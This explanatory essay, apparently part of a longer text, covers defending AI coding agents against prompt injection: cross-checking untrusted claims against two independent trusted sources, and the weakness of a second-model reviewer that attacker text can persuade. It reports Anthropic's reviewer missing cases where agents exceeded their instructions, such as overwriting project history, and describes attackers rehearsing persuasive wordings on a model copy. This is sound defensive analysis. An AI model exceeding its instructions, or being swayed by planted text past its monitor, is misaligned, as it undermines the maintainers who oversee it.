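Louck's memory system accepts agreement between two independent trusted sources, such as a company's internal registry and a bank's confirmation, in place of a user's approval. Repeated untrusted text never counts, and an item can't support itself. Ten untrusted accounts recommending the same download address therefore don't count as support. This rule is sensible because the September 2026 campaign used 74 accounts.

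Suppose the installer in issue 482 downloads a compiler from another company. The agent could look for the download address the stranger gave in that company's signed release file and in an operating system's package list. If both contain it, the agent may use it. The stranger influences which address the agent looks up, but he can't make an address pass the check unless both sources already list it, so the endorsement is robust.

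Two sources that copy from the same place are not independent. If the package list takes its addresses from the company's website, an attacker who breaks into that website can change the addresses in both. An operator has to know where each source gets its data, which the software can't easily work out. Requiring three sources instead of two gives more protection, but more legitimate values will have too few matching sources and need a person's approval.

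This method works for facts that somebody has already recorded, such as addresses, version numbers and account details. It can't confirm that a program crashes on the stranger's unusual printer, because no trusted source has that printer. The maintainers have to reproduce such faults or rely on their own judgement.

People can also serve as the independent sources, as in Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. But two tired reviewers can still miss most dangerous requests. If each catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Reviewers who see the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance.

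### Why a model can't be the checker

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* rejects using a second model to check whether a stranger's text can be trusted, because the text can persuade the checker to accept it. For example, if the checker has to decide whether a package name is the right one, an attacker can publish a package whose name contains the claim that it is. Under the formal condition, the checker's decision has level 0 because its input includes level-0 text, so it can't raise anything to level 2. Nobody specified in advance which texts the checker will accept, so an attacker can try any wording that might persuade it.

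Clark and Wilson's requirement rules out a model too, because nobody can certify that it handles every possible input correctly.

Hiding persuasive text from the reviewer helps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the agent's actions but sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of earlier calls, where injections usually arrive, and the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer. The tool calls can still contain a stranger's words, for example when the agent writes them to a file. In a run started by an event, there may also be no user message to compare the calls with, only the maintainers' general instructions.

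In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, later attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. The reviewer still missed 7% of these cases after Anthropic had strengthened it.

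The reviewer nevertheless did far better than people in the experiment with 1,053 testers, where it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have blocked 943, six more. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its models with the reviewer on. But only about 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the reviewer off, so that test is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect.

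A person who reads a stranger's report can also be persuaded by it, so human approval doesn't strictly meet the condition either. The operator makes an exception because maintainers are entitled to decide what goes into their project, and they can check a claim against things the stranger didn't write. An attacker also can't test wordings on maintainers beforehand, whereas he can try thousands on his own copy of a model, or on the same commercial service, before he opens the issue.

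An operator can use a model alongside any of these methods if the model can only refuse, like GitHub's threat detection. But in an unattended run, nobody can overrule its false alarms. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it stops after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Issue 482 would then have to wait for a maintainer.
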